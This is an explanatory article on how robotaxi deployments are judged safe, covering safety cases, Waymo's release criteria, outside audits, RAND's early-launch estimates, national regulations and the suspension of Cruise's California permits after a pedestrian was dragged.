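Injury counts don't cover every reason to stop a deployment, since Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hurting anyone. Some events therefore have to be sufficient reason to stop even if they happen only once. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has in the past blocked a Waymo deployment or restricted one already under way.

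### The safety case

Even before the first stage, a company needs a reason to think the cars are safe enough to start, which it usually sets out in a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (quoted in Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*).

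The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Waymo's broad claim is that its service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo then divides the hazards into those caused by the vehicle's hardware and design, those caused by the way it drives, and those caused by running the service, including remote assistance. A claim about driving might be that the cars will have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in a particular city, with simulated takeovers and the record of earlier releases as evidence. A reviewer would then look for reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence, for example that the earlier releases never drove in snow.

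UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address, along with hazards and mistakes that developers might overlook. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance. It calls for an independent assessment and for companies to keep checking the safety case after deployment. If a safety case assumes that cars will almost never enter a closed lane and they do so 13 times in two months, the company has to revise the case even if nobody was hurt.

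### Waymo's twelve criteria

In 2025, Waymo published the criteria it uses to approve releases, new areas and new vehicles. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards, from faulty parts to foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced the risks that exceed a target |
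| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates at each severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
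| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law in test scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How it handles situations likely to cause serious injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
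| Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm each software bug could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks rated above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a separate Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the final judgement is qualitative, because the company doesn't think anyone can yet combine all these risks into one number.

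Favarò and colleagues say Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. But they don't publish the targets, and argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely, or whether Waymo has relaxed a target since the previous release.

The criteria cover the rules of the road, which include stopping for a school bus. Waymo still deployed the release with the school-bus fault about three months after publishing the criteria, so a thorough list of criteria doesn't guarantee that the tests will find every fault.

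### Who checks the case

One objection is that the developer writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern and say that publishing the method should help reduce it. Waymo also has a separate team write the safety case and another reviewer check it, but they all work for the company.

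An outside audit can be a better answer, depending on what the auditor examines. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistance. They found that the safety case programme followed an international standard and guidance from an industry consortium.

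TÜV SÜD's audit shows that Waymo has a sound process and follows it. Waymo's announcement doesn't say that TÜV SÜD recalculated the predicted crash rates or decided independently that the cars were safe enough. Two months later, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. The mistake shows how little an audit of procedures can guarantee about a particular decision, though it doesn't discredit the audit.

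An auditor could instead challenge the argument itself by requesting the raw data, rerunning the analysis and choosing some of the test scenarios. Gatik, which develops driverless delivery trucks, commissioned an outside audit of its safety case for removing the driver and promised to publish the findings, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024). Publication matters because the developer usually pays the auditor, and published findings let readers judge how thorough the audit was.

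As a further check, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggested that every company demonstrate its cars under a similar test protocol. This would make it harder for a developer to pick only the tests its car passes.

### Launch early or wait?

If the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace, waiting for better evidence also leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated the number of these deaths in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the comparison under many assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

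The early launch saved more lives in nearly all the short-term results and all the long-term ones. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of lives, and in many of the long-term results it was more than half a million.

A simplified calculation shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose driverless cars take over another 3% of US driving each year after launch, and improve from 10% safer than human drivers in year 1 to 90% safer in year 11, whether or not they are on sale. With 36,640 road deaths a year, launching in year 1 saves about 441,000 lives over 30 years, and launching in year 11 saves about 208,000. Only 35,000 of the 233,000 extra lives are saved in the first ten years, before the cars are 90% safer. The rest are saved later, because the early launch has put more driverless cars on the road by then. Kalra and Groves also expected cars to improve faster with experience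 on the road, which would widen the gap.

The result therefore depends on whether people keep adopting the cars after seeing early ones crash. If those crashes permanently halved the rate of adoption, the early launch would save about 220,000 lives in this example, and its advantage would almost disappear. People who already want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers might well react that way to cars that are only 10% safer.

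Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose 7,000 of the 36,640 people killed are pedestrians, which is close to recent levels. A car that cut all other deaths by 20% but killed 30% more pedestrians would reduce the total by about 10% and pass the test, while 2,100 more pedestrians died each year. Careful drivers whose death rate is a third below average would also raise their risk by 35% if they switched to a car with a death rate 10% below average.

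The largest practical difficulty with deploying cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers is that no regulator could tell when they had reached that point. By RAND's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths takes about 51 billion miles of driving. A regulator would have to rely on simulation and injury counts instead, and would sometimes approve a car that was worse than human drivers. An early launch is easier to defend when the fleet is small and the company has agreed to stop after a few injury crashes.

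Waymo's record doesn't settle the debate, because its cars seem to have been much more than 10% safer by the time they had driven enough miles to check. Their 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the 75% standard if that standard applied to injuries, but Waymo could only show the reduction by deploying the cars.

### What governments ask for

None of the main sets of rules requires enough driving to prove a low death rate.

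| Jurisdiction | Main evidence | Minimum mileage |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer's certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards, then crash reports | None |
| California | Test results, operating conditions and a passenger safety plan | 50,000 miles at each test stage under a 2025 proposal |
| United Kingdom | Evidence that the car can drive itself safely and legally | None in the 2024 Act |
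| European Union | Audits, safety documents, simulation, and track and road tests | None |
| China (2021 national trial rules) | Track tests and a clean record in road tests | 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres before carrying passengers or goods in trials |

US manufacturers don't need federal approval for driving software. They certify that the vehicle meets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears later. Vehicles without conventional controls may need an exemption. Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Such exemptions normally limit deployment to 2,500 vehicles a year.

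NHTSA is removing some older requirements. In June 2026, the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for autonomous driving (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, says the braking performance standards would stay the same (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

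Morrison also wants the first federal tests of how automated cars behave, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Office of Management and Budget listed the project at its earliest stage, with a target date of October 2026 for requesting public comment. NHTSA would identify skills the cars need, devise repeatable tests for each, and choose measures to predict and track safety. The listing mentions no minimum mileage.

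Morrison says manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That certainty would help a company decide whether to build the vehicle, but a fixed test encourages developers to prepare for the test itself. Open autopilots have passed hard scenarios and failed easier ones, so NHTSA would have to vary the scenarios and keep monitoring the cars in service.

Cities want the federal rules to cover more than crashes. NHTSA published interim guidance on automated vehicles in July 2026. NACTO, which represents city transport agencies, asks NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to address remote assistance and cars that emergency crews can't move quickly.

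California, unlike the federal government, requires permission before a company removes the driver. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Waymo has had to return to both agencies as it grew. The DMV approved wider operating conditions for Waymo in March and November 2025, and after the March approval Waymo sent the commission a revised passenger safety plan.

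The DMV's April 2025 proposal would require 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only injury-crash rates about 16 times the human benchmark or higher. The minimum therefore ensures that a company has some experience, but meeting it provides almost no evidence about whether the car is safer than human drivers.

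### Britain, Europe and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company would be legally responsible for how each approved car drives, and inspectors would investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. It said in 2025 that it would allow small commercial pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme.

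The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, check its simulations and run their own tests. As first adopted, the rules capped each type at 1,500 vehicles a year. They also include a possible target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. The death rate for US drivers in 2025 was nearly three times as high. Demonstrating the target rate on the road would take about 750 million miles without a death, but manufacturers can support the claim with other evidence.

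The United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations for Europe, Japan and many other countries takes a similar approach. Its regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, in force since 2021, uses a model of a careful driver to decide which collisions a car should be able to avoid. The body has also drafted a global regulation for automated driving that relies on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service.

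China has the most explicit stages. Under national trial rules from 2021, a company starts with road tests and can then apply to carry passengers or goods in trials, on roads that local authorities choose. Before those trials, its cars must complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of tests in the same area without breaking traffic law or causing a crash. Driving 1,000 kilometres without a crash rules out only crash rates above one per 207 miles, so this too is a check for obvious faults. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved China's first two Level 3 models, but only on specified roads, with one limited to 50 kilometres per hour and the other to 80.

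### How Cruise lost its permit

California's handling of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how a regulator can reverse a deployment. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. While the Department of Motor Vehicles investigated, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

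On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver caused the first collision, and even an alert driver might not have avoided the second. The car then made its own error by pulling over. Engineers had programmed this as a safe response to a crash, but the software didn't recognise that a person was under the car. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software.

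Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and didn't mention the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they never described the dragging aloud, although about 100 employees already knew of it.

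On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

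The crash alone gave the DMV a reason to restrict the cars until Cruise fixed the fault. Cruise's reporting of the crash probably made the response much harsher. After the earlier fire-engine crash, the DMV had let a smaller fleet continue, and it later barred Waymo from freeways but not from other streets. A partial limit works only if the regulator can rely on the company to report the next failure. Once the DMV no longer trusted Cruise's account of a crash, it had little basis for choosing a safe number of cars.
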